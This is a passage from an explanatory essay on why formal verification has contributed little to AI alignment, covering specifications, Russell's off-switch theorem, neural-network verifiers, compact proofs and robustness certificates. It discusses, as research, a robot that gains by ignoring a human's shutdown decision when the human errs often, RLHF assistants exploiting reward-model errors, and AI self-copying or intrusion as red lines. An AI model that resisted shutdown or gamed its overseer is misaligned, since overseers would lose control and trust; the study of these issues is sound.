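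Christiano replied that if a specification is somewhat slower than the system, verification should need only somewhat more computation. Shah accepted this, but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would require consulting the specification orders of magnitude more often than training does, and that complex environments would widen the gap. Christiano doubted that this was true in general. He suggested that avoiding catastrophe might be so easy that even a random model does it, while useful behaviour takes up almost all of a model's capacity. Verification might then add little to the computation needed for training. Shah agreed that his objection was not a clear obstruction.

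The two ended up closer on cost than they began, but neither had a way to obtain the first trusted overseer, and there still isn't one. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to estimate from a model's internal workings how often the model would cause a catastrophe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, lists "something to align to" among the ingredients the plan needs. This would be a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or states of the world, even if the function is slow and impractical. The account calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and says the group has spent very little time on it recently. The lack of a solution is therefore only weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved, since the people best placed to use one have mostly worked on other things.

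### "Provably beneficial" AI

In 2021 Quinn Dougherty, a programmer with experience of proof assistants, asked whether formal verification could help prevent an AI catastrophe. He distinguished three cases:

- Formally specifiable safety: someone will write down what safe AI is, and also find a version that software can work with.
- Informally specifiable safety: someone will write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but nobody will be able to turn it into such a version, or the work will be too great to be practical.
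- Nonspecifiable safety: nobody will ever write it down.

Formal verification applies only in the first case. Shah, summarising the essay for his newsletter, wrote that nobody seemed to expect that case to hold. Dougherty put the burden of proof on anyone who did, and wanted them to describe a danger in which the outcome depends on whether a program meets a particular specification.

Stuart Russell's work is the hardest to classify, because he has long called for AI that is "provably beneficial". In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) proposes that researchers define a formal problem, assume that a robot solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that people are better off with the robot than without it. They would then move the mathematical framework "gradually towards reality". In Russell's version of the problem, the robot's only goal is to satisfy human values, but it starts out uncertain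 what they are and learns about them from human behaviour.

Russell thus accepts much of step 2. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues for this design because people "cannot necessarily articulate" their values. The theorem uses an unknown quantity U, the value of an action to the human, in place of a list of those values. It requires the robot to perform well as measured by U, whatever U turns out to be.

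His best-known result concerns a robot with an off switch. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its planned action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Its expected results are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who knows which is true: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

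Waiting is best because the human allows the action only when it is good. In general, the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell states as a theorem that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off, and calls the robot "provably beneficial".

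The result depends on how often the human makes the wrong decision. If this happens a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in this example. Once e exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by ignoring the human.

In the terms of the 2015 agenda, Russell has moved much of the difficulty from the requirement ψ to the environment assumption φ. Instead of a formal account of what people value, he now needs one of how their behaviour reveals what they value. He acknowledges that this is hard in his 2017 slides, which describe people as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he reports some progress, including a system that works out what a Minecraft player is trying to build and helps. But he still lists the irrationality of real people as an important open problem, and says that systems of this kind are some distance from replacing today's chatbots.

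Dougherty thought Russell was aiming for formally specifiable safety, but that his principles were far too imprecise for it. He also found little in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) about how to check that real software follows them. The book does sketch the kind of theorem Russell would like, which would show that a machine built from certain components, with certain learning algorithms, will very probably behave almost as well for people as any machine with the same abilities could. Shah placed this work in the second case, where the mathematics exists but not in a form that a verifier can use.

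Shah's reading fits the work so far. The off-switch theorem is a proof about a design in a simplified world. To apply it to a product, someone would also have to prove that the software implements the design and show that the product's users resemble the human in the model.

### Learned rewards and written constitutions

Developers can steer assistants without a formal account of human values, which might suggest they already have a usable specification. In RLHF, developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the assistant. A reward model is a precise mathematical function, so a prover could in principle try to show that every answer scores above some threshold.

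Such a proof would have the same weakness as the second draft. A reward model can guide training if it is right about most of the answers the assistant currently produces, and developers can collect new judgments when it goes wrong. But a score used as a specification has to be right about every answer the proof covers, including strange ones that nobody has rated. Training also tends to steer the assistant toward the score's errors. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out that exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective in RLHF.

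A reward model's score also has no natural boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, so someone would have to choose the threshold. Some newer methods train the assistant directly on people's comparisons of answers, which leaves no separate reward model to serve as a specification.

The comparisons record only part of what people value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

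Developers can also write a constitution, a set of principles in ordinary language, and have an AI model judge answers by it. People can read and debate the principles, which makes them easier to assess than a reward model. But a prover cannot use them as written, because natural language has no formal semantics, as *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) observes. A principle such as "do not help people cause serious harm" becomes a mathematical function only when a model interprets it, and a proof would then be about that model's verdicts.

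Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and can do so in text anyone can read. He expected that developers would soon be able to use such a model's judgments of outcomes as an adequate "human value function". Critics replied that this function would still be a proxy for human values.

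If Barnett is right, step 2 needs rewording, because a specification of what people want may already exist in a form a computer can run. But this specification is a large neural network, made of billions of numbers that nobody can read and check, and the prover would have to reason about it as well as the assistant. Better models have made the specification much more accurate, but they haven't made it easier to prove anything about it.

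### Properties narrow enough to specify

The best reply to the argument is that verification does not need a specification of everything people want. Many useful properties are narrow enough to write down. Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of its learned parts. For example, nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like, but it is straightforward to require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object, without mentioning the network that recognises pedestrians.

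Even a list of strings can be the right specification. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether language models reveal any of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection. The harm lies largely in printing a listed address, so the formal test measures nearly the same thing people are worried about. For each of five models, the researchers showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their test distribution produce a listed address more than 10% of the time. A developer could act on that result without first defining human values.

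Russell makes a similar argument about dangerous AI in a 2024 talk. He agrees that "safe" is too general to define, since it depends on context and culture. He instead proposes "red lines", behaviours so clearly unacceptable that developers should have to prove their systems will never engage in them. His examples include systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

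Some of these examples are easier to specify than others. Copying is an event inside a computer, so engineers could require that no program send the model's files to an unapproved address, and could try to prove that the ordinary software controlling the files meets this requirement. Breaking into a computer is harder to define because it depends on who has permission to do what, although access rules record some of those permissions. Advice on biological weapons raises the problem of dangerous instructions again. Whether a paragraph counts as such advice depends on what it means and what the reader already knows, which can't be determined from a log of computer events.

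The reply therefore refutes step 4 if "cannot deliver alignment" means that verification has nothing to contribute. It does not show that verification could establish that a general assistant does what people want. In 2018, Christiano expected verification to provide part of a solution, a position between these two.

### Why the difficulty became decisive

Russell and colleagues had already written in 2015 that nobody can verify a specification, yet they still recommended verification. This argument can explain why researchers later turned away from verification only if something gave it more weight after 2015.

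One possible explanation is the move from bounded tasks to open-ended language. The systems in the 2015 discussion included vacuum cleaners, cars and aircraft. Their designers could often state an important requirement in physical terms, such as a distance or a clean floor. An assistant produces text on any subject, and any harm depends on what the text means and what someone does with it. Specifying the whole system helps much less here, because the specification would have to cover the reader too.

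The dates only partly fit this explanation. Kumar and Fallenstein warned in January 2017 that specifications for AI were unclear, and Christiano wrote his essay a year later, well before general-purpose assistants were in wide use. They were thinking about advanced AI in general. The move to language more plausibly explains why the difficulty later applied to the systems companies were building and selling.

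Second, training stopped depending on a written objective. In 2015, a missing specification was a problem for almost everyone. A designer who trained a robot by rewarding it usually had to write the reward by hand, and "pick up as much dirt as possible" has the same flaws as a reward that it has as a specification. Once developers could train systems on people's comparisons of different behaviors, they could make progress without writing the objective down, but researchers who wanted proofs still had to write it.

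*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an attempt to build a system that continues stories without injuring anyone in them. The researchers trained a classifier to filter the continuations, gave people tools for finding its failures, and trained it again on what they found. They never had to define an injury formally, so they could start work at once. They could measure whether the filter was improving, but they had no proof that it would catch every injury.

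The second change probably influenced researchers' choices more, because it gave them something else to work on. Neither change made narrow properties harder to specify, so the missing specification of human intent cannot explain why so few newcomers worked on proving such properties.

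## The size and form of learned models

Even when someone can write down a narrow property, it is hard to prove that a trained network satisfies it. The number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of units, and the network lacks the labelled parts that let engineers verify a large chip or program piece by piece.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

A neural network consists of many small calculations, called units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In much verification research, this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0.

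Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its output y is their sum. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

The simplest method works out a range for each unit separately. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. It doesn't refute it either, because the method ignores the fact that the hidden units share an input, and y could only reach 2 if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

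Splitting the problem into cases brings that fact back:

- If x ≥ 0, the hidden units are x and 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the hidden units are 0 and −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so the property holds.

Verifiers can sometimes avoid splitting by using straight lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels and leaves 1, which is the exact maximum of the sum. In larger networks, though, straight-line bounds lose some accuracy at many units, so the best verifiers combine them with splitting.

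A unit whose sum is always positive or always negative needs no split, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases. With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. For n = 300, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified networks with 300 such units each. Earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. The 45 networks were an early prototype for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding, and together they could replace a table of more than two gigabytes with less than three megabytes of data. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

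The researchers avoided most of the splitting. Their program first assigns the units values that may break the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, it needed to split only about 10% of the units.

They tested ten properties. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The program proved it for all 42 networks tested, in a total of just under eight hours. Another requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours, with more than 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

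After about 11 hours, the program also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A different property failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

Running time depended heavily on how many inputs a property covered. One property tested was local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a fixed small distance of a given input. In one test, the program took six seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network side by side, but succeeded only on small networks. Their program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They monitored the rounding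 errors but could not guarantee that these never affected a result.

They also proved that the problem is hard in general. Asking whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has a list of clauses, and each clause says that at least one of three statements is true. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

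1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 when at least one statement is true and 0 when none is. A network can therefore check every clause, and a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles. But this is a result about the worst case. Katz and colleagues solved most of their own problems despite it.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

Developers can also train a network so that a method that needs little computation is enough to verify it. At DeepMind, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues did this with the crudest method above, which calculates a separate range for each unit, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Pushmeet Kohli, who led the company's verification team, was a co-author.

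If the inputs to a layer have ranges with midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and constants b, then the outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. Working out all the ranges takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so developers can afford to do it at every training step. They then train the network to reduce a mixture of two errors:

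κ × (error on the actual image) + (1 − κ) × (worst error the ranges allow)

Training starts with κ = 1 and no change to the image, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and allows larger changes.

The networks adapted surprisingly well, and the crude ranges gave nearly as good results as an exact solver, which takes more computation. Gowal and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The exact solver could not rule out a wrong answer for 67.96% of the images, compared with 68.44% for the crude ranges.

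Training for verification reduced accuracy, however. On small versions of the ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 categories, an ordinarily trained network got 51% of unaltered images right. The network trained for verification got 16% right, and the researchers could certify its answer for only 6%, even with each colour value allowed to change by just one step. One likely reason is that this training penalises any network whose ranges are loose, including harmless networks such as the two-unit one above.

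Later work has improved these results only modestly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks trained with recent methods of this kind. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps, the best network is certifiably right on 35.5% of images, compared with 32% in 2018. Results are much better when networks are trained for smaller changes. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 2 steps is certifiably right on 66% of images. It gets 83.5% of unaltered images right, compared with 57% for the network trained for 8 steps.

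### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved much more. The winner of the 2026 competition solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The organisers now allow about two minutes for each problem on the collision-avoidance networks, including problems that originally took days to solve.

One deliberately simple entry suggests how much splitting contributes. It ran a quick search for counterexamples, then used straight-line bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter of the winner's total. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this entry ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks leave out problems that simple bounds can solve.

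Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 competition entries gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The organisers hope to eventually require a certificate with every "yes".

The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the competition has only 18 problems about it. Each problem concerns changes to a single image, and in some only one pixel changes. Another set of networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

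Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition includes two that classify images, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow because larger ones are difficult to verify. Some of the competition's image generators contain transformers and are much larger, but they have only five inputs.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain many "attention heads", which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and multiplies it with similar lists, called keys, from that token and the ones before it. The resulting scores determine how much each token contributes to the head's output. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that this multiplication is the main obstacle to verifying attention. Finding the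 exact worst case is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query and the keys can all vary, but a computer can find it efficiently if the query is fixed.

Existing tools also bound one operation at a time, so, like the separate ranges in the two-unit network, they add up worst cases that can't all happen together. Ataei's method bounds the operations jointly. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, it gave tighter bounds than two standard straight-line methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each bound covers only one head and small changes to the numbers it receives, which is far from a theorem about what the whole model writes. Ladner and colleagues cite a paper from September 2026 on steps towards verifying large GPT models, so this limit may be changing.

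Researchers can prove things about much larger models if they consider one prompt at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues built a program that bounds the chance that an answer passes a test, and it works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The program runs the network without analysing its interior, so the computation required depends mainly on how many answers the program must explore.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Inputs covered | Work |
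|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is suitable | A whole range of encounters | Katz and colleagues |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same | Small changes to one image | Ladner and colleagues |
| One attention head of GPT-2 small | about 197,000 | The output moves only so far in a given direction | Small changes to the numbers the head receives | Ataei |
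| VGG16 | 138 million | The label stays the same | Small changes to one image | Ladner and colleagues |
| Open language models | 4–70 billion | The answer passes a test with at least a certain probability | One prompt | Wadhwa and colleagues |

Proofs about larger networks generally cover fewer inputs. Nobody has come close to proving a property of a large language model for every prompt.

Model size also fits the timing of the shift better than the lack of a specification does. In 2017, a network of 13,000 parameters was near the limit of what verifiers could handle. Verifiers have since improved considerably, but the models that alignment researchers most wanted to understand grew much faster, to billions of parameters. By 2020, the gap was visibly widening.

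### No parts to prove things about

Size alone can't explain the difficulty. Modern chips contain billions of transistors, yet chip designers routinely use formal verification, because a chip is made of blocks with known functions. The team that verified the seL4 kernel had the same advantage, because people had designed its data structures and knew what should always be true of them.

The hope for AI systems in the 2015 agenda relied on the same kind of structure, with agents made of separate modules. An engineer could try to prove, for example, that the module for choosing actions never picks one whose predicted outcome is below a certain value.

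This theorem does not apply to any known part of a language model. The model passes a long list of numbers for each token through a series of layers, and the attention heads and other units in each layer add their results to that list. Training adjusts all the weights together so that the model predicts text better or earns higher ratings. Nobody assigns one part of the model to hold beliefs and another to hold goals. If a model has something like a goal, many parts may contribute to it, and engineers would have to find it before writing a specification that refers to it.

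The way language models generate text also makes them harder to verify. A model picks each token partly at random and adds it to its next input, so a theorem about a whole answer has to cover hundreds of runs of the network and every token that could be picked in each. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that most verifiers assume a network gives a single fixed output for each input.

Networks that control machines show that these problems don't come from learning alone. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers nine control tasks. For each, the verifier must prove that a learned safety test works over the entire range of states, so that a system starting in a safe state stays in one. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but their inputs are physical quantities such as position and speed, which an engineer can use directly in a specification. The verifier can also combine the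 network with a model of the machine, much as the 2015 agenda described.

The result is only as good as that model. Another set of problems, about keeping a small quadcopter stable, uses a small neural network to model the aircraft's physics. In the agenda's terms, the environment assumption φ includes the claim that this network describes real flight accurately enough.

### Compact proofs

Even if nobody designed a network's parts, researchers might be able to discover them after training and use what they learn in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on very small transformers. A compact proof avoids checking every input by using an explanation of the algorithm the network has learned. Christiano's Alignment Research Center funded the project.

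Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has a single attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The team trained 151 such models, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. Unlike proofs of local robustness, the theorems give a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

The team first worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the numbers it gives weight to. The model usually outputs the number with the most weight, which is usually the largest.

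This explanation shortens the proof in stages. Without any understanding of the model, the only option is to run it on every input. But the output is built from a weighted average of what the head copies, and Gross and colleagues used this fact to prove that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, if the model gives the right answer for the sequences made from 50, 31 and 7, and for those made from 50, 31 and 20, it must also be right for the input 7, 50, 20, 31.

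Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The weight a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. A proof can therefore treat the last number's effect as a small error and assume its worst case, instead of calculating the weight for each pair of numbers.

| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
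|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small errors | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle row shows the most encouraging result. Understanding the model reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The saving would be even greater for longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, but the computation for the shortcut grows only with the square of the input's length.

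Better understanding also seemed to produce stronger results from proofs of the same length. The proved accuracy tended to be higher when a model's attention head matched the simple description more closely.

The last row shows the main obstacle. The explanation leaves out many small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. More layers would probably make this worse. If each layer could at worst double the error it receives, 20 layers could multiply it by about a million, even if in practice the errors mostly cancel. The researchers suspected that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

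By 2025, Quinn Dougherty considered this paper "approximately a negative result". Dougherty thought it had been the last real chance to verify neural networks in time to matter, and that it had failed because such proofs would take too much computation for real transformers. If the computation scales only slightly better than cubically even for a toy model on a toy task, there seems little hope of verifying a large one. Dougherty's work now focuses on the ordinary software around AI systems.

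The verdict seems right, but the best argument for it is the lack of a complete explanation of large models, rather than the amount of computation. In the paper, the computation required by the shortcut grows with the cube of the vocabulary, the number of different tokens the model can receive. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 10²¹ operations, far fewer than developers use to train a large model. But the formula depends on a proof that works for one layer and one simple task. Nobody has an explanation of a large language model complete enough to start from, and whatever the explanation left out would pass through dozens of layers.

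Gross and colleagues had largely anticipated this criticism. They named compounding errors as the key challenge and suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center has since taken a similar approach. It may be more useful for large models, but its results would not be proofs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers on compact proofs, also presents such proofs as a way to judge explanations of a network. Unlike a poor explanation, one that captures what the network does should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. Interpretability researchers can benefit from this even if nobody ever proves a large model safe.

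### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Some researchers think proving advanced AI safe is impossible in principle. They usually start from Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this to systems that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite themselves. It proves that no algorithm can, in a practical amount of time, certify every safe system of this kind and never certify an unsafe one. Nor can an algorithm tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself.

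These results concern arbitrary programs, and engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem applies to the property "always returns the larger of two numbers", yet it is easy to prove that a simple two-branch program has it. The theorem rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program, but it allows one that accepts only programs supplied with a valid proof. Such a checker will reject some safe programs, but developers can respond by writing programs that are easier to prove safe, as the seL4 team did.

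Likewise, a self-modifying system can refuse any change to itself that doesn't come with a proof, as Kumar and Fallenstein proposed for their toy agent. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice, because a system that accepts only provable changes is less general than one that can change in any way. That is true, but whether the loss matters depends on what the system is for, and the theorems don't address this.

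A trained network with fixed weights is also a finite object. If its inputs have a maximum length, an algorithm could in principle determine whether it has a precisely stated property by trying every input. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system is decidable in this sense. The obstacle is that checking it may take far too long.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once under their definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and it is an AGI only if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve.

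The simplest form of the argument uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise, it stops. A safe system can't answer yes, because that answer would be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system itself can never give the right answer.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the word "incompatible" might suggest. A system that declines to answer one contrived question about itself fails this definition of AGI, yet it could still do almost any useful work. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result does not rule out looser definitions that would be good enough in practice.

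Engineers can therefore look for systems that they can prove things about, but the theorems give little indication of how much usefulness those systems would lose. Evidence from certified training suggests that networks lose a lot, even when the properties to be proved are modest. The ordinary software around a network loses much less, because programmers can give it whatever structure a proof needs. The size and form of learned models gave newcomers to alignment research good reason to avoid proofs about trained networks, but don't explain why so few worked on the software that controls what those networks can do.

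## Properties that could be proved and properties that mattered

Researchers who wanted to verify trained networks needed a narrow property to prove, and most chose local robustness, which concerns only small changes to a single input. It suited verifiers but had little to do with the failures that worried alignment researchers, which gave newcomers another reason to work on something else.

### Local robustness

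In 2013, researchers found that they could make a good image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. The requirement that this never happen around an image x fits on one line:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in which no entry is larger than ε or smaller than −ε

Here f(x) is the label the network gives, δ is a list of changes to the image's colour values, and ε is the largest change allowed. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives a more general version that works with other measures of distance. The formula needs only a network, an image and a value for ε, and doesn't refer to what the image shows, so the same property works for any image classifier and different groups can test their verifiers on the same problems.

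A certificate for one image covers a huge number of variants. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If each value can move up to 8 steps in either direction, the certificate covers about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images.

A robustness certificate for one photograph does not cover the next, and it does not show that the label is right unless someone has checked the original's label. It can also fail to cover changes that people barely notice. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness 20, 20, 200 and 200, and a slight camera movement changes them to 20, 20, 20 and 200. The third value has changed by 180 steps, far outside the certified range.

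Requiring that no change smaller than ε alter the label of any possible image would not help, because every image would then have to get the same label. A long series of such changes can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, or into any other image. Seshia and colleagues describe a looser requirement, that similar inputs get similar outputs, but then someone has to define "similar" for outputs too.

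### The argument for verification

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot argued that testing can't give security guarantees. If testers find 40 inputs that fool a network, they know at least 40 such inputs exist, but a security engineer needs an upper limit on the number. Attackers can also use inputs that nobody tested, and a network that withstands a quick method of attack may fail against a slower, more thorough one.

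Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that "we should verify, but so far we only know how to test." They thought testing was enough for now because networks were so easy to break, but they expected verification to become necessary as defences improved.

Later results supported doubts about testing. A 2018 review listed 18 proposed defences that were weaker than first reported. Kohli and colleagues found many networks that seemed robust against weak attacks but had essentially zero accuracy against stronger ones.

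But Goodfellow and Papernot also saw that verifiers were proving too little. A useful guarantee would cover every "legal" input, meaning every input the network ought to classify correctly, and nobody can list all the photographs a camera will ever take. The small region that verifiers check around each known photograph is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep it small so that people will agree everything in it deserves the same label, but the full set of pictures that deserve the label is much larger and irregularly shaped.

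Writing down that shape for stop signs would come close to defining what a stop sign looks like, and designers train networks largely because they can't write such a definition.

### What attackers actually do

A year later, Goodfellow co-wrote the best-known criticism of this research, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and where the changes would have to be undetectable, but found no compelling example.

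Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

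Gilmer and colleagues also questioned whether robustness to tiny changes is worth having if the network gets worse at recognising ordinary signs. Networks trained for verification have this drawback.

The criticism was aimed at papers that claimed to improve security, and Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there could be other reasons to study small changes. Kohli and colleagues gave one in 2019, though they did not mention the critics. They called small changes to images "an excellent testbed" for developing methods, and said they had begun to explore properties that matter directly in the real world.

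This is a reasonable defence. A method that can't handle tiny changes to one picture is unlikely to handle anything more complicated, and researchers later used the same methods for other properties. But a testbed is useful only if people eventually move beyond it, and many didn't. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) still describes local robustness as a "toy" specification typical of earlier work on verifying networks. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. It points out that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certificates, and that users may expect too much from the word "guaranteed".

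More meaningful properties were available. Seshia and colleagues describe a loan-approval network that, if two applicants differ only in income and it approves the poorer one, should approve the richer one too. This property is as easy to write down as local robustness, and applicants would care about it. It can be stated this simply because income is one of the network's inputs, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself.

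For images, Seshia and colleagues suggest describing a scene, including the cars, the pedestrians and the road, and then having a program draw it. The proof would show that the network gives similar answers for similar scenes. It could cover a pedestrian taking a step to the left, which changes many pixels a lot. But it would apply to real streets only if the program depicts them accurately.

### Word substitutions

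Researchers also adapted local robustness to text. A word can't change by 3%, so they needed a different definition of a small change. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word in a text with a similar one. They tested this on film reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative.

Each word had up to eight possible replacements, chosen by a method that keeps words with opposite meanings apart. A language model then removed replacements that made the text much less natural. Even so, the median review had 10³¹ variants, and one had 10²⁷¹.

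Jia and colleagues considered making the network treat all similar words as identical. But if "good" is similar to a second word and that word is similar to a third, the network must treat all three as identical. This would have put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allowed each word in the original review to be replaced only by words similar to it, not by words similar to its replacements.

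A network represents each word as a list of numbers. Jia and colleagues worked out the range each number could take across all permitted replacements for the word, then passed these ranges through the network, as DeepMind's researchers had done with images. They also trained the network to keep the final range narrow.

| Training | Correct on original reviews | Correct after a search for harmful replacements | Provably correct for all replacements |
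|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | not given here | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| For verification | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last row is a good result for verification. The proof covers nearly all the reviews for which the search found no replacements that fooled the network, and accuracy on the original reviews drops moderately. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while searching for harmful replacements took more than three hours.

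The certificate does not cover added words, deleted words or paraphrases. Jia and colleagues called the kind of robustness it does certify "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) extended certificates of this kind to BERT, a much larger language model. The method randomly replaces words in the input many times and combines the model's answers. The certificate applies to this combined classifier, and computing it doesn't require looking inside the model.

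Both methods certify a label, but a chatbot writes text, and there is usually no single correct answer that should stay the same when a user rephrases a question. In 2019, Jia and colleagues did not know whether their method could give useful bounds even for machine translation.

### Certificates for language models

Later researchers mostly avoided having to bound what happens inside a large model. Some proved properties of a filter placed around it, while others examined only its answers.

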